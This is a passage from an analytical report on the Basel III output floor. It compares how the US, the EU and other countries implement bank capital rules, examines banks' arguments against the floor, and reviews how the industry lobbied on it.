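| September 2024 | Globally important banks | +9% |
| March 2026, new approach alone | The nine banks covered | +1.4% |
| March 2026, with a lower surcharge for globally important banks | The nine banks covered | −2.4% |
| March 2026, with stress-test changes as well | The nine banks covered | −4.8% |

The estimates cover different groups of banks, so comparisons between them are only approximate. The last figure means the nine banks would need about $42 billion less common equity than they do now. The whole fall from +1.4 to −4.8 percent comes from the surcharge and the stress tests, which are separate from the output floor. Arnal and Lannoo make the same point about the capital savings most often cited in the European debate.

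The change also varies widely around the average among the nine banks. The regulators put its standard deviation under the new approach at about 8.7 percentage points, several times the average. RWA would fall by 18 percent for lending to companies but rise by 31 percent for trading-related business, so the effect on each bank would depend partly on its mix of the two.

All three versions would have ended the use of internal models for credit risk, but they differed in how much capital the replacement required. American banks had little reason to defend the models because the Collins Amendment had already removed most of the models' benefit.

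By 6 December 2026 the United States still had no final rule. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finish shortly. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) cites an official notice scheduling the vote for 10 December. The March proposal had no starting date, and the regulators asked for comments on the timing.

### Where banks' own judgement remains

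The new approach still leaves some room for banks' judgement of credit risk. A loan to a company would get the 65 percent weight if the bank's own rating system classed the company as investment grade, meaning fairly unlikely to default. American law bars the regulators from relying on credit rating agencies for this, so the classification has to come from another source. The 2023 proposal also required the company or its parent to have listed securities, as the Basel text does. The 2026 proposal drops that requirement.

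As safeguards, a bank would have to use the same ratings in important business decisions, update them at least once a year and have them independently validated against outside information. Debevoise describes the arrangement as a way to draw on the rating systems that banks built for the advanced approaches without feeding their estimates directly into the capital formula. It gives a bank much less freedom than an internal model does, because the bank chooses between two weights and cannot produce a weight of 15 percent. But under the Basel weights, moving a company from just below investment grade to investment grade cuts the capital requirement by 35 percent, which gives banks a reason to rate borderline companies generously.

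The single calculation may also conflict with the Collins Amendment, which is still law. The regulators estimate that a third of banks with less than $100 billion of assets would have requirements 5 to 10 percent lower under the new approach than under the revised standardised one. If the same were true of a very large bank, its requirement would be lower than the general one. The regulators would let any bank choose the new approach, which may help them argue that it is generally applicable too.

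### When the standard figure becomes a ceiling

Banks would still use their own models for trading risk. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) explains that the models would have to measure expected shortfall instead of value at risk. Expected shortfall is the average loss on days when losses exceed a threshold they should rarely reach. The change would make it harder to leave very large, rare losses out of a model's risk estimate. A new standardised approach would be the fallback.

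Arnal and Lannoo point out that this standardised figure could sometimes cap the modelled one. If the model gave a higher figure, a bank could use the standardised figure instead, with its supervisor's approval. For a bank whose standardised figure for market risk is 4, the table compares this cap with a 72.5 percent floor applied to market risk alone, though the Basel floor applies to the bank's total.

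| Model's figure | With a 72.5% floor | With the standardised figure as a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |

The cap lets a low result from the model count in full but limits a high one. Its one advantage is that a bank never has to hold more capital because it built a better model. But a high result may mean the model has found a risk that the standardised approach misses, which is when a supervisor would most want the bank to act on the model's result.

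The lack of a floor makes little difference to the nine banks taken together. Under the proposal, about $7,300 billion of their RWA would come from standardised calculations and $546 billion from market risk. Even if their trading models produced a figure of zero, a 72.5 percent floor on the total would have an effect only if the standardised figure for market risk exceeded about $2,770 billion, five times the $546 billion under the proposal.

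The difference could matter a great deal for a bank that mostly trades. Suppose such a bank has risk-weighted assets of 30 from other business, and its market risk adds 70 under the standardised approach but 35 under its own models. Its total would be 65 in the United States, but the Basel floor would raise it to 72.5.

### Why Europe cannot use this as a precedent

The United States has dropped the floor, which was in its 2023 proposal but is not in the 2026 one. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* calls the rejection of the floor for market risk the most notable departure from the Basel standard and warns that other countries may relax their own rules in response. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, expected the US move to leave the EU with difficult decisions.

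But a European bank that asked for American treatment would have to give up its credit models. At the Basel risk weights and without a floor, the example bank's RWA would be 138, made up of 136 for standardised credit and operational risk and 2 for modelled market risk. That is 36 percent more than the 101.5 it would have with models and the full floor. Even if the weight on every loan in asset class A fell from 100 to 65 percent, the total would be 110. If the bank kept its credit models and had no floor, its RWA would be 76, but neither American proposal would allow this.

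Arnal and Lannoo argue on these grounds that the American plan is no precedent for weakening the EU floor in general. They also cite a European Central Bank analysis of how EU banks would fare under the American rules in force before the reform. The largest banks would face stricter requirements than under CRR3, partly because of the legal limits on models and partly because of the higher American surcharge. Mid-sized banks would face somewhat looser requirements. The analysis gives few details of its data and methods, so it is better evidence of the direction of the gap than of its size.

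European banks have a better case on trading. Both systems allow models for trading risk, and the American rules would be looser in some respects. Most American banks with less than $5 billion of trading business would be exempt from the market risk rules, while the comparable EU threshold is €50 million. This supports narrow relief for trading, which the EU has already granted, but not a lower floor for mortgages and company loans.

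### The same bank in seven places

Other governments adopted the floor on very different timetables. The last column of the table applies each country's rules as of December 2026 to the example bank, assuming that its standardised RWA is 140 everywhere outside the United States. This is a simplification, since countries have also changed the standardised weights.

| | Start of the floor | Level in December 2026 | Full 72.5% | Example bank's RWA |
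|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | 72.5% | January 2023 | 101.5 |
| Canada | 2023 | 67.5% | No date | 94.5 |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | 65% | January 2028 | 91 |
| Japan | March 2024 | 60% | March 2029 | 84 |
| European Union | January 2025 | 55% | January 2030 | 77 |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | None yet | January 2030 | 76 |
| United States | None | None (Collins Amendment applies) | None planned | 126 |

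With capital of 10, the bank would report a ratio of 13.2 percent in the United Kingdom, which has no floor, 9.9 percent in Australia and 7.9 percent in the United States. For now, the staggered timetables make such ratios less comparable across countries, although the floor was supposed to make them more comparable.

Canada started early but has paused its floor at 67.5 percent. Its supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, began at 65 percent in 2023 and planned to reach 72.5 percent in 2026, ahead of the Basel timetable. In July 2024 it postponed the next increase by a year, and in February 2025 it suspended increases until further notice. It promised banks at least two years' warning before resuming, so a decision taken now could not raise the floor before December 2028.

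The United Kingdom postponed its starting date three times, from January 2025 to July 2025, then to January 2026 and then to January 2027. But the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, kept January 2030 as the date for the full floor by shortening the phase-in. The British floor will therefore start at 60 percent, which would immediately raise the example bank's RWA from 76 to 84.

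### How one delay justified another

Supervisors justified several of these postponements by pointing to other countries. When the Prudential Regulation Authority chose January 2027, it said it was waiting for clarity about American plans. A month after that decision, Canada's supervisor gave uncertainty about other countries' timetables as a reason for its suspension. The EU cited both the United States and the United Kingdom when it postponed its trading rules, but these reasons were not independent, because the United Kingdom was itself waiting for the United States.

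Each decision was defensible on its own. Banks in London, Paris and New York compete for the same trading clients, and a bank that needs more capital for a trade may lose the business to one that needs less. A supervisor who goes first annoys the banks at home, while one who waits loses little because the Basel agreement has no penalty for being late. But every postponement gave other supervisors an example to cite, and the United States could delay the others by not deciding.

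The argument is weaker for the loans that the floor affects most, because a French bank rarely competes with an American one for a mortgage in Lyon. Even so, Canada's suspension covers the whole floor, including its effect on mortgages.

Supervisors had cited uncertainty as their reason for waiting, and the American proposal of March 2026 removed much of it. Supporters of relief in Europe could then cite the lack of an American floor instead of American delay.

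Australia, Japan and Switzerland began applying the floor without waiting for the United States. Australia's banks do most of their business at home or in New Zealand, so they had less to fear from foreign competition. That explanation fits Japan and Switzerland less well, because both are home to banks that compete with American ones around the world.

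## Do the banks' arguments against the floor hold up?

Banks cite foreign competition as one reason to lower the floor. They also argue that the floor treats safe loans like risky ones, that it suits American banking better than European, that supervisors have already repaired the models, that lending will shrink, and that the floor will override the models at most banks. Several of these complaints are about the standardised risk weights rather than the floor's level, and the EU could change those weights while keeping the floor at 72.5 percent.

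### Two mortgages with the same standardised weight

The floor can weaken a bank's reason to prefer safe borrowers. Suppose a bank can make either of two €200,000 mortgages, each for 70 percent of the property's value. It expects to lose 20 percent of either loan if the borrower defaults, but thinks one borrower is twice as likely to default as the other. The table uses the Basel risk weights and the 8 percent minimum ratio.

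| | Safer mortgage | Riskier mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated default probability | 0.5% | 1% |
| Standardised risk weight | 30% | 30% |
| Modelled risk weight | 15.6% | 25.1% |
| Capital if the bank is above the floor | €2,490 | €4,010 |
| Capital if the floor sets the bank's total | €3,480 | €3,480 |

Once the floor sets a bank's total, each new loan adds 72.5 percent of its standardised weight, regardless of the model's estimate. Suppose the riskier borrower pays 0.15 percentage points more interest, or €300 a year, and expected losses are €200 higher. The bank is then €100 better off before the cost of capital. If each euro of capital costs the bank ten cents a year more than a euro of deposits, the extra €1,520 of capital required under the model costs €152, so the bank earns €52 more from the safer loan. Under the floor, the riskier loan needs no extra capital, so the bank earns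 €100 more from the riskier loan.

A bank that owned only the safer mortgages could replace about 65 percent of them with the riskier kind before its modelled risk-weighted assets reached the floor. Those modelled assets would rise by about 40 percent while the bank's capital requirement stayed the same.

However, the bank in this example always has at least as much capital as its own model requires. The floor lets it take more risk, but only up to the level its capital already covers. Banks that use the standardised approach have always needed equal capital for these two mortgages, and they still turn down weak borrowers because they bear the losses.

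The objection also assumes that the bank's estimates are right. For mortgages this is fairly plausible, since the average bank in the Basel Committee's retail study slightly overpredicted defaults. It is less plausible for large companies, where German banks' estimates were furthest off for the borrowers they rated safest. The European Commission's staff paper extends the argument to loans for aircraft, ships and infrastructure, and to leasing and trade finance, where defaults are rare and banks have long experience, although the rarity of defaults also makes the estimates hard to check.

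The standardised weights do separate some safe mortgages from risky ones. If the safer borrower wanted to borrow only half the property's value, the standardised weight would be 20 percent and the loan would add 14.5 percent under the floor instead of 21.75. But the weights don't reflect the difference between the borrowers in the example. A standardised table that took account of income, say, could separate the two loans without changing the 72.5 percent floor.

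### Are the weights wrong for Europe?

European banks keep most of the mortgages they make, while American banks pass many of theirs to government-sponsored enterprises, chiefly Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This makes the same floor more likely to affect a European bank. For example, a bank might have mortgages with standardised RWA of 60 and modelled RWA of 31, and company loans with standardised RWA of 60 and modelled RWA of 51. Its modelled total of 82 is below the floor of 87, so the floor applies. If it sold all the mortgages, its modelled RWA would be 51, above the new floor of 43.5, and the floor would no longer affect it.

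The Commission's staff call this "not a calibration issue but a structural feature" of European finance. The description is fair, but it weakens the case for a lower floor. Selling mortgages reduces the capital a bank needs because somebody else then bears the losses. If a bank keeps its mortgages, its capital should depend on how large the losses could be, not on how many mortgages American banks keep.

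The argument about companies without credit ratings is better. According to the staff paper, bonds and other debt securities make up only 3 percent of companies' liabilities in the EU, compared with 6 percent in the United States and 7 percent in the United Kingdom. Few European companies therefore have a rating, and without one even a strong company generally gets a standardised weight of 100 percent. The American proposal would allow 65 percent for a similar company, so two equally safe companies could get different weights because of where their bank is.

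The European Banking Authority's *Basel III Monitoring Exercise Results* (2024), which covers 152 banks at the end of 2023, shows that the full floor would add 9.7 percent to the Tier 1 capital requirements of banks that lend mainly to companies, but only 2.7 percent at retail-oriented banks. Part of the larger increase offsets other parts of the same reform, which cut the company lenders' requirements for modelled credit risk by an amount equal to 6.5 percent of their total requirements.

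Companies' reliance on bank loans also varies widely across Europe. Bank loans are 12 percent of corporate debt in Ireland and 70 percent in Austria, so a rule tailored to Europe as a whole would still fit some countries badly.

Besides, the EU has already adapted the Basel rules to its banks. Counting only the basic Basel requirements and buffers, the EBA estimated that the unmodified Basel text would raise Tier 1 requirements by 6.1 percent and the EU's version by 1.7 percent. The largest adjustment is a lower capital requirement for loans to small and mid-sized companies, which reduced the credit-risk part of the increase by 2.0 percentage points. An exemption for some derivatives reduced the increase by another 1.6 points.

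A more serious charge is that the Basel Committee calibrated the standardised weights "using US data only". The staff paper lists this as a criticism of the floor without endorsing it or giving a source. The known history of the negotiations gives some reason to doubt it, because European members had a large part in them and Germany pushed for the more detailed standardised weights that the Committee adopted. But this history does not show what data the Committee used, so the charge is neither proven nor refuted.

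Even if the weights were based on American data, they would be too high only if comparable European loans lost less in bad years. Banks and supervisors can check this using loss records. They already do so for the EU's temporary mortgage relief, but not for the relief for unrated companies.

### What five years of repairs found

Alexander reported the French supervisor's argument that the floor has outlived its purpose. That argument relies partly on the European Central Bank's (ECB) Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM). Supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks between 2017 and 2019, according to an ECB newsletter (2021). They examined models for credit risk, market risk and the risk that the other party to a financial contract fails to pay. Banks could keep using their models, though some had to accept conditions.

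The investigators made more than 5,000 findings of non-compliance and judged about a third of them material. The ECB (2021) reported that the corrections added about €275 billion to banks' RWA. This raised the RWA calculated by the reviewed models by about 12 percent, which implies an earlier total of about €2.3 trillion. Arnal and Lannoo put the resulting fall in banks' common equity ratios at about 0.7 percentage points.

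The ECB quoted Andrea Enria, who chaired its supervisory board, as saying the exercise "confirms that consistently implementing internal models is possible". Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described the same result as a €275 billion understatement of risk, caused partly by banks underestimating their losses on defaulted loans.

TRIM supports both sides because the same 12 percent measures how much the models improved and how far they had been from the rules. Supervisors had already approved these models, yet finding their faults took years of inspections. The gap is too large for the banks' errors to have mostly cancelled out, though it does not show that they all ran in one direction, since inspectors have more reason to look for estimates that are too low.

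For the Basel Committee's example bank, a correction like TRIM's would be useful but would not replace the floor. The bank's models produce 52 of its 76 in RWA, and adding 12 percent to that part would bring the total to 82. The full floor is 101.5, so the correction would close about a quarter of the gap. TRIM does not show whether the rest of the gap reflects safe loans or remaining optimism in the models.

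It also doesn't show whether banks' estimates now agree. TRIM raised the average risk weight, but two banks can both correct their models and still give the same borrower different risk weights. Arnal and Lannoo believe that material differences remained, but give no figure. Supervisors could settle this by repeating the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise, in which 32 banks rated the same borrowers. If the estimates were now close together and matched later defaults, the case for a high floor would be much weaker.

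Banks also keep changing their models and making new loans, and the German study found the largest errors in new lending. The European Commission's staff point out that supervisors still monitor models and review changes to them. That reduces the risk of new errors, but it relies on supervisors finding them, and a floor limits the damage from the errors they miss.

The repairs do support a narrower complaint about double counting. Supervisors set extra capital requirements for individual banks, known as Pillar 2 requirements, partly because they doubt the banks' models. If the floor already covers that doubt, a bank has to hold capital for it twice. Arnal and Lannoo, who defend the floor, accept this but want supervisors to correct the Pillar 2 requirement rather than change the floor.

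### Will banks lend less?

A bank that needs more capital can raise it, keep more of its profit or make fewer loans. If it is short of capital and its shares are cheap, making fewer loans may be easiest. Small and mid-sized companies would suffer most from this, because they have few other places to borrow. EU banks lend them about €2.6 trillion, according to the staff paper.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the loan. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 13.5 percent of RWA, and capital again costs ten cents per euro a year more than deposits. On the safer mortgage above, the floor adds about €1,670 of capital, which costs an extra €167 a year. To recover that, the bank would have to raise the interest rate by 0.08 percentage points, which would deter few home buyers.

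For a very safe company without a rating, the effect is several times larger. If the bank puts the default probability at 0.1 percent, the modelled weight is about 26 percent, assuming a 40 percent loss after default and a maturity of two and a half years. Without the temporary relief, the floor would raise the weight to 72.5 percent, and the bank would need to add about 0.6 percentage points to the interest rate. With the relief, it would need to add a little under 0.3 points. A company facing such an increase might well borrow elsewhere if it can.

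This calculation again assumes that the bank's estimate is correct. Based on how often German banks' safest group of borrowers actually defaulted between 2008 and 2012, unsecured loans to them needed a risk weight of 76 percent. A risk weight of 72.5 percent would have been slightly too low, though the period included a severe recession.

### Why the forecasts fell

Forecasts of the total increase in capital requirements have fallen, but not mainly because the floor is expected to add less. In 2017 the European Banking Authority (EBA) expected the whole Basel package to raise European banks' Tier 1 requirements by 12.9 percent. The table shows later estimates from the EBA's 2024 study, as percentages of existing Tier 1 requirements. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

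| Date of data and rules assumed | Output floor | Other risk-based changes | Leverage ratio offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, Basel text | +6.6 | +9.8 | −2.7 | +13.7 |
| December 2022, Basel text | +6.7 | +9.6 | −3.7 | +12.7 |
| December 2023, Basel text | +6.6 | +8.4 | −8.9 | +6.2 |
| December 2023, EU law with all EU requirements | +5.7 | +3.1 | −1.0 | +7.8 |

The offset arises because the leverage ratio already requires some banks to have more capital than the risk-weighted rules do. If a bank needs capital of 9 under the risk-weighted rules and 10 under the leverage ratio, it must have 10. When the floor raises the risk-weighted requirement from 9 to 11, the bank's overall requirement rises by only 1, from 10 to 11. A larger offset accounts for 6.2 points of the 7.5-point fall between 2021 and 2023, while the floor's own contribution hardly changed.

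The last row is closest to what banks will face. It includes the EU's adjustments, which lower capital requirements, and the buffers and bank-specific requirements that European authorities add to the Basel minimum. With these additions, the leverage ratio is the tighter rule for fewer banks and most of the offset disappears, so the total is higher than in the row above even though EU law is softer than the Basel text.

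The floor adds €66.8 billion to Tier 1 requirements of about €1,175 billion. But most banks already have more capital than they need, so the total shortfall for the entire package was only €5.1 billion, down from the €39.7 billion the agency estimated in 2017. The increase in requirements and the shortfall measure different things, and people on each side of the debate tend to quote the one that suits them. The shortfall is the amount of new capital banks must find to obey the law. It leaves out the cost to a bank that wants to keep the same cushion above a higher requirement.

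The EBA projects that the floor will add 0.1 percent to Tier 1 requirements in 2026 and 1.4 percent in 2030, when it reaches 72.5 percent. It will add 5.7 percent in 2033, after the temporary reliefs have expired. About three quarters of the increase therefore comes from the end of the reliefs, not from the rising percentage that banks complain about today.

More recent figures do not show a steady decline. The EBA's *The European Banking Sector Enters Period Of Geopolitical Uncertainty* (2026) projects that the full floor will raise Tier 1 requirements by 4.7 percent, compared with 5.7 percent in the earlier study. The projected shortfall is €0.4 billion in 2030 and €12.7 billion once the reliefs end, more than the earlier study's €5.1 billion. Two exercises later, using mid-2026 data, the floor's impact was larger than in previous editions, according to an EBA press release. These projections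 assume that banks do not change their balance sheets, although they have until 2033 to do so.

### What lending figures can show

Lending has grown since the floor took effect, but this is almost no evidence of how the full floor would affect lending. Loans to households and companies rose by 2.7 percent in 2025, according to the EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026), and at the end of that year the floor determined the requirements of only two banks.

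Surveys of companies are more informative about capital requirements in general. The European Commission's staff cite an ECB survey in which only 1 percent of firms had a loan application rejected in 2025, down from 3 percent in 2024. The share facing any obstacle to a bank loan, including partial approvals and offers they declined, fell from 15 to 7 percent. The share of firms that apply has also fallen, from 34 percent in 2014 to 24 percent. The most common reason firms give for not applying is that they have enough money of their own. Small firms still face more obstacles than large ones.

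This fits the view of the Eurosystem and of Arnal and Lannoo that there is no evidence of capital requirements holding back lending in the euro area. But according to the same staff paper, banks' share of companies' debt financing in the EU has fallen by 11 percentage points since the financial crisis, to 46 percent, because stricter rules forced banks to reduce their balance sheets. The ECB estimates that other lenders' share of credit to companies rose from about 15 to about 30 percent over roughly the same period.

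Much of the lending may therefore have moved to other lenders instead of disappearing. That matters for banks' profits, and it may matter for safety if the new lenders face weaker supervision. But a shift between lenders gives less support to claims about the total supply of credit, such as the French banking federation's estimate that its proposals would allow €496 billion of lending.

Banks also have room to absorb the full floor. In the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025), the full EU rules lowered the tested banks' combined common equity ratio by 1.29 percentage points, mainly because of the floor. Even in the test's severe recession, the ratio stayed above 11 percent under those rules. In the scenario without a recession, banks had €526 billion more common equity than they would need at the end of 2027, about eight times what the floor adds to requirements. That spare capital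 is spread unevenly, so a few banks could still have to cut back.

Any loss of lending also has to be weighed against the cost of bank failures. Arnal and Lannoo note that the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the EU's stress test in July 2011, months before governments rescued it. They put the fiscal cost of the crisis-era rescues at roughly 10 to 13 percent of the EU's GDP. The floor would prevent only some of these losses, but forecasts that count only the cost of capital omit them.

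### How many banks will the floor constrain?

The Committee presented the floor as a backstop, a limit that matters only when the main calculation goes wrong. If the floor determined most banks' requirements, the models would hardly affect capital and banks would have less reason to maintain them. The European Commission's staff paper supports this argument with the figure that the floor or the leverage ratio constrains nearly 80 percent of EU banks, citing the European Banking Authority's 2024 report.

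The counts in that report are much lower.

| Which rule sets the bank's requirement | EU law, all EU requirements | Basel text only |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted rules, without the floor | 110 | 87 |
| Output floor | 33 | 21 |
| Leverage ratio | 9 | 44 |
| Floor or leverage ratio, share of 152 banks | 28% | 43% |

Neither column comes close to 80 percent, and the staff paper does not explain its figure. If the paper weighted banks by size instead of counting them equally, the share would be higher, because the floor affects large banks more. The floor adds 8.6 percent to the Tier 1 requirements of the EU's globally important banks and 2.0 percent to those of the smaller banks in the sample. But the paper states that nearly 80 percent "of EU banks" will be constrained, and the report's share by number is 28 percent.

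The paper's other figure, about 20 large banks constrained by the floor, is compatible with the 33 in the table because it covers only the banks that the ECB supervises directly, 18 percent of which are constrained. The 33 are 22 percent of the European Banking Authority's larger sample, which includes banks elsewhere in the EU and in neighbouring countries. The authority's March 2026 projection is also 33 banks.

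About one in five is more banks than a backstop for rare failures should constrain, but when the Basel Committee agreed the floor in 2017, it expected 72.5 percent to be the tightest requirement for about a third of large banks worldwide. The European figures cover more small banks, which tend to use models less, so the comparison is rough. Still, they provide no evidence that the floor will constrain far more banks than the negotiators intended.

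The EBA estimates that, under EU law, removing the floor altogether would raise the number of banks constrained by the leverage ratio from 9 to 13.

### A lower floor or different weights?

Lowering the floor percentage can have the same effect on one loan as lowering its standardised weight, but very different effects on the rest of a bank. Suppose the modelled weight of 15.6 percent is right for the safer mortgage at the start of this section. The EU could bring the mortgage's minimum down to that level by cutting its standardised weight from 30 to 21.5 percent, or by keeping that weight and lowering the floor from 72.5 to 52 percent. The second change would also reduce the minimum for an unrated company loan from 72.5 to 52 percent, although nobody had shown that company loans were any safer.

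The complaints about safe mortgages and unrated companies concern particular types of loans, so they justify at most changing the weights for those loans. The case for lowering a weight is strongest where a long record of losses, including a bad period, shows that it is too high. Some European mortgages may meet that test. The flat 100 percent weight for unrated companies is hard to defend, but the EU would need a better way to identify strong companies than the banks' own default estimates. It could use debt and earnings from audited accounts, for example.

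The lending argument does not justify a lower percentage either. The floor affects interest rates most for the safest unrated companies, and a better standardised weight would help them directly. The sudden increase in 2033 is a reason to phase out the reliefs, as the EU already plans to do for part of the mortgage relief, but the phase-out can still end at the full floor.

Two of the arguments could justify a lower floor if they were true. The first is that the models are now accurate across all kinds of lending, so the floor mostly requires capital that isn't needed. TRIM does not establish this, but a new comparison of banks' estimates with one another and with actual defaults could. The second is that the floor has become the main constraint on most banks, but the European Banking Authority's counts contradict this.

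Unlike lowering the floor, lowering a standardised weight would reduce requirements at every bank, including those that use no other calculation. That would be fairer to small banks than the present reliefs are. But if the new weight were too low, there would be no second figure to reveal the mistake. A weight below the Basel one would also put the EU further from the agreement it signed in 2017.

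## How much of the weakening was the banks' doing?

Banks asked for many of the changes that softened the limits on their models, but this alone does not show that the banks caused those changes. They objected to most of the new limits, so some objections were bound to match the outcome. Governments and supervisors also had their own reasons to soften the rules. Cases where banks and governments wanted different things are more informative, as is research on whether regulators follow the positions of their largest bank.

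### What banks asked for in 2016

The Institute of International Finance (2016), a global association of large financial firms, replied in detail to the Basel Committee's March 2016 proposals. It accepted that risk weights varied too much and that some kinds of loan default too rarely for banks to model them precisely. It objected mainly to the Committee's plan to replace models with three or four crude risk categories, and it offered an alternative for each type of loan.

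Other associations made broader demands. The Clearing House's *Comments in Response to Consultative Document* (2016), from an association owned by the largest commercial banks, urged the Committee to withdraw its proposals. It argued that nobody could judge the proposals while the Committee was still rewriting the standardised approach that would replace many of the models. In December, when an output floor looked likely, the European Banking Federation's *Finalisation of Basel III without output floors* (2016) asked for an agreement that had no floor and left models for company loans intact.

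The Committee neither withdrew the proposals nor dropped the floor. The table compares the Institute's more specific requests with the final agreement.

| | Request, June 2016 | Agreement, December 2017 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output floor | At most a backstop that catches outliers | 72.5%, expected to constrain a third of large banks | Refused |
| Countries that allow no models | Should not count as following Basel by simply opting out | Still count | Refused |
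| Large companies | Models where banks have enough default data, otherwise foundation IRB | Foundation IRB only, above €500m of revenue | Partly granted |
| Loans to banks and insurers | Models only sort loans into categories with fixed weights | Foundation IRB | More than requested |
| Specialised lending | Judge each type separately, with more categories for those that lose models | Foundation and advanced IRB both kept | More than requested |
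| Minimum loss given default, mortgages | 10%, or 5% with mortgage insurance | 5% | More than requested |
| Minimum loss given default, company loans secured on property | 15% | 10% | More than requested |

In four of the seven rows, banks received more than the Institute had requested. They also received more than the Global Financial Markets Association had requested in one case. Its joint response with three other groups (GFMA, 2016) suggested that regulators set both the default probability and the loss given default for loans to banks, but the final agreement lets the lending bank estimate the default probability itself.

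Someone other than the banks' associations must have wanted these concessions. Individual banks may have asked for more in private than their associations did in public. Governments may also have pushed for the concessions, especially in countries where mortgages or specialised loans had caused few losses.

The Institute had not asked to keep models for equities, the only exposures that lost them completely. It wanted only lower fixed risk weights.

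### Wins and losses in the EU law

Banks had further requests when the EU turned the agreement into law between 2019 and 2024.

| Request | Result in CRR3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A "parallel stack", with the floor applied only to the Basel requirements | The floor applies to all requirements | Refused |
| The floor applied only to whole banking groups | It also applies to individual banks, with an exemption inside one country | Refused |
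| Lower weights in the floor calculation for unrated companies and safe mortgages | Lower weights until the end of 2032 | Partly granted |

Supervisors opposed the parallel stack. Andrea Enria of the European Central Bank warned lawmakers that departing from an international agreement would damage the EU's reputation, according to GlobalCapital's *Enria warns EU lawmakers against ‘creative approaches’ to Basel III*. Governments that might have to pay for failed subsidiaries opposed applying the floor only at group level. On the lower risk weights, banks and many governments both wanted cheaper credit for companies and home buyers.

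The partial win was valuable. Until they expire, the reliefs would remove 85 percent of the full floor's effect on the Basel Committee's example bank, assuming it had as many qualifying loans as in the earlier calculation.

Banks therefore lost where a powerful public body had a strong reason to resist them, and won where governments had a reason to agree. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the banks could not get whatever they wanted.

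### The requests of 2026

The European Banking Federation's *Response to targeted consultation on the competitiveness of the EU banking sector* (2026) warns that lending will become more expensive if the reliefs for unrated companies and low-risk mortgages expire. It no longer argues that banks would struggle to meet the rules. It says banks already meet the full requirements, so the problem is "capital efficiency", not a lack of capital.

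The French banking federation also wants the EU to freeze the floor at its current level of 55 percent (FBF, 2026). The floor hardly affects the example bank at that level, so a freeze would spare it almost the whole increase even without the reliefs.

In April, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, wrote to the EU's financial services commissioner to ask for permanent reliefs (Deutsche Bank, 2026). His letter lists supporters of the bank's main proposals, including the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (a member of GFMA), the Institute of International Finance and groups representing companies that borrow from banks. One of these groups, BusinessEurope (2026), wants better standardised weights for unrated companies and property loans, whether or not a bank calculates the floor. This would also help small banks without models, which the present reliefs put at a disadvantage,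 so it could win over banks that have little reason to support relief for their larger competitors.

The industry's position on data has shifted too. In 2016 the Institute offered to accept a stricter minimum number of observed defaults for company models. Deutsche Bank now wants looser data requirements for ship and aircraft loans, because these loans default too rarely for banks to meet the current ones. The loans are different, but in both periods the industry supported the data standard that would let banks keep modelling.

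The banks have been promised proposals, but the law has not changed yet. Deutsche Bank asked for a first legislative package in 2026, and the proposals are due later than that.

The European Commission made a late change to its July report that may have helped the banks. In a leaked draft, it promised to "evaluate the impact of the output floor", but in the published version it promised to "make clear proposals". The draft mentions a decision of 4 June, so officials changed the sentence in the last six weeks before publication, well after the consultation closed. The texts do not show who asked for the change.

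### How banks made their case

Banks had far more access to EU lawmakers than their critics did. In Social Europe's *How the banking lobby diluted EU regulation* (2023), Michael Peters of the campaign group Finanzwende counted meetings about Basel III using the EU lobby register and officials' mandatory disclosures. Between the end of 2019 and early 2023, banking industry representatives met Commission officials 176 times, or about once a week, while civil-society groups met them twice. The industry also met the members of Parliament leading work on the bill around 200 times, compared with four times for civil-society experts. The French and German banking associations met the Commission most often.

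These numbers measure the banks' access and effort, not their influence. Banks would have many meetings about a technical banking law even if officials ignored most of their advice, and they lost the argument over the parallel stack in the same period. But a lawmaker who hears from one side fifty times as often as the other will probably know that side's examples and figures better.

Banks also supplied much of the evidence. The Institute of International Finance planned its own impact study alongside the Committee's official one in 2016, and The Clearing House had already published research on the standardised approach. The Institute's letter included charts from Global Credit Data, which pools banks' loan records. The charts showed that defaults among large companies stayed below banks' predictions even at the height of the financial crisis. Behn and colleagues used German central bank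 records and found the opposite for company loans under approved models, so the findings depended heavily on the choice of data.

Deutsche Bank's 2026 response shows that the way an estimate is presented can matter as much as the estimate. The bank calculates that if lending grows by 2 percent a year, EU banks will need €65 billion more common equity by 2030. It describes this total as more than 100 percent of the average annual increase over the past decade, but banks would have five years to add what they have typically added in a little over one. Even in the bank's fastest-growth scenario, they would need about three and a half years' worth of typical increases. The calculation excludes the output floor, which would raise the amount needed.

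In November 2014, a month before the Committee published its first paper on the new floor, a task force of 43 banks gave regulators 78 recommendations for making models more consistent. According to the Institute of International Finance, some regulators, including the European Banking Authority, used the work in their own reviews. Lall, who studied Basel II and the beginnings of Basel III, argues that the outcome of financial rule-making depends heavily on timing and sequence. In this case, the banks already had an alternative to offer, which was to repair the models and keep them. The French supervisor now uses the completed repairs as an argument against the floor.

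Banks also appealed to national authorities. The European Banking Federation sent copies of its December 2016 letter to central bankers and supervisors across Europe, and to the EU's financial services chief. One recipient, Andreas Dombret of the Bundesbank, had called a month earlier for an agreement without a floor, so the letter cannot have caused his opposition to it.

Lobbying continued after CRR3 became law. Deutsche Bank's *Implementierung von Basel III (CRR III/CRD VI) und Review anderer potenzieller Regulierung* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, notes that many of the pending technical standards would contain important details about how the rules apply. In 2025, large member states, central banks and lenders were all trying to soften the new rules, according to Risk.net's *CRR III hangs in the balance as member states push for changes*. Because they were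 pushing at the same time, it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

### Do regulators follow their largest bank?

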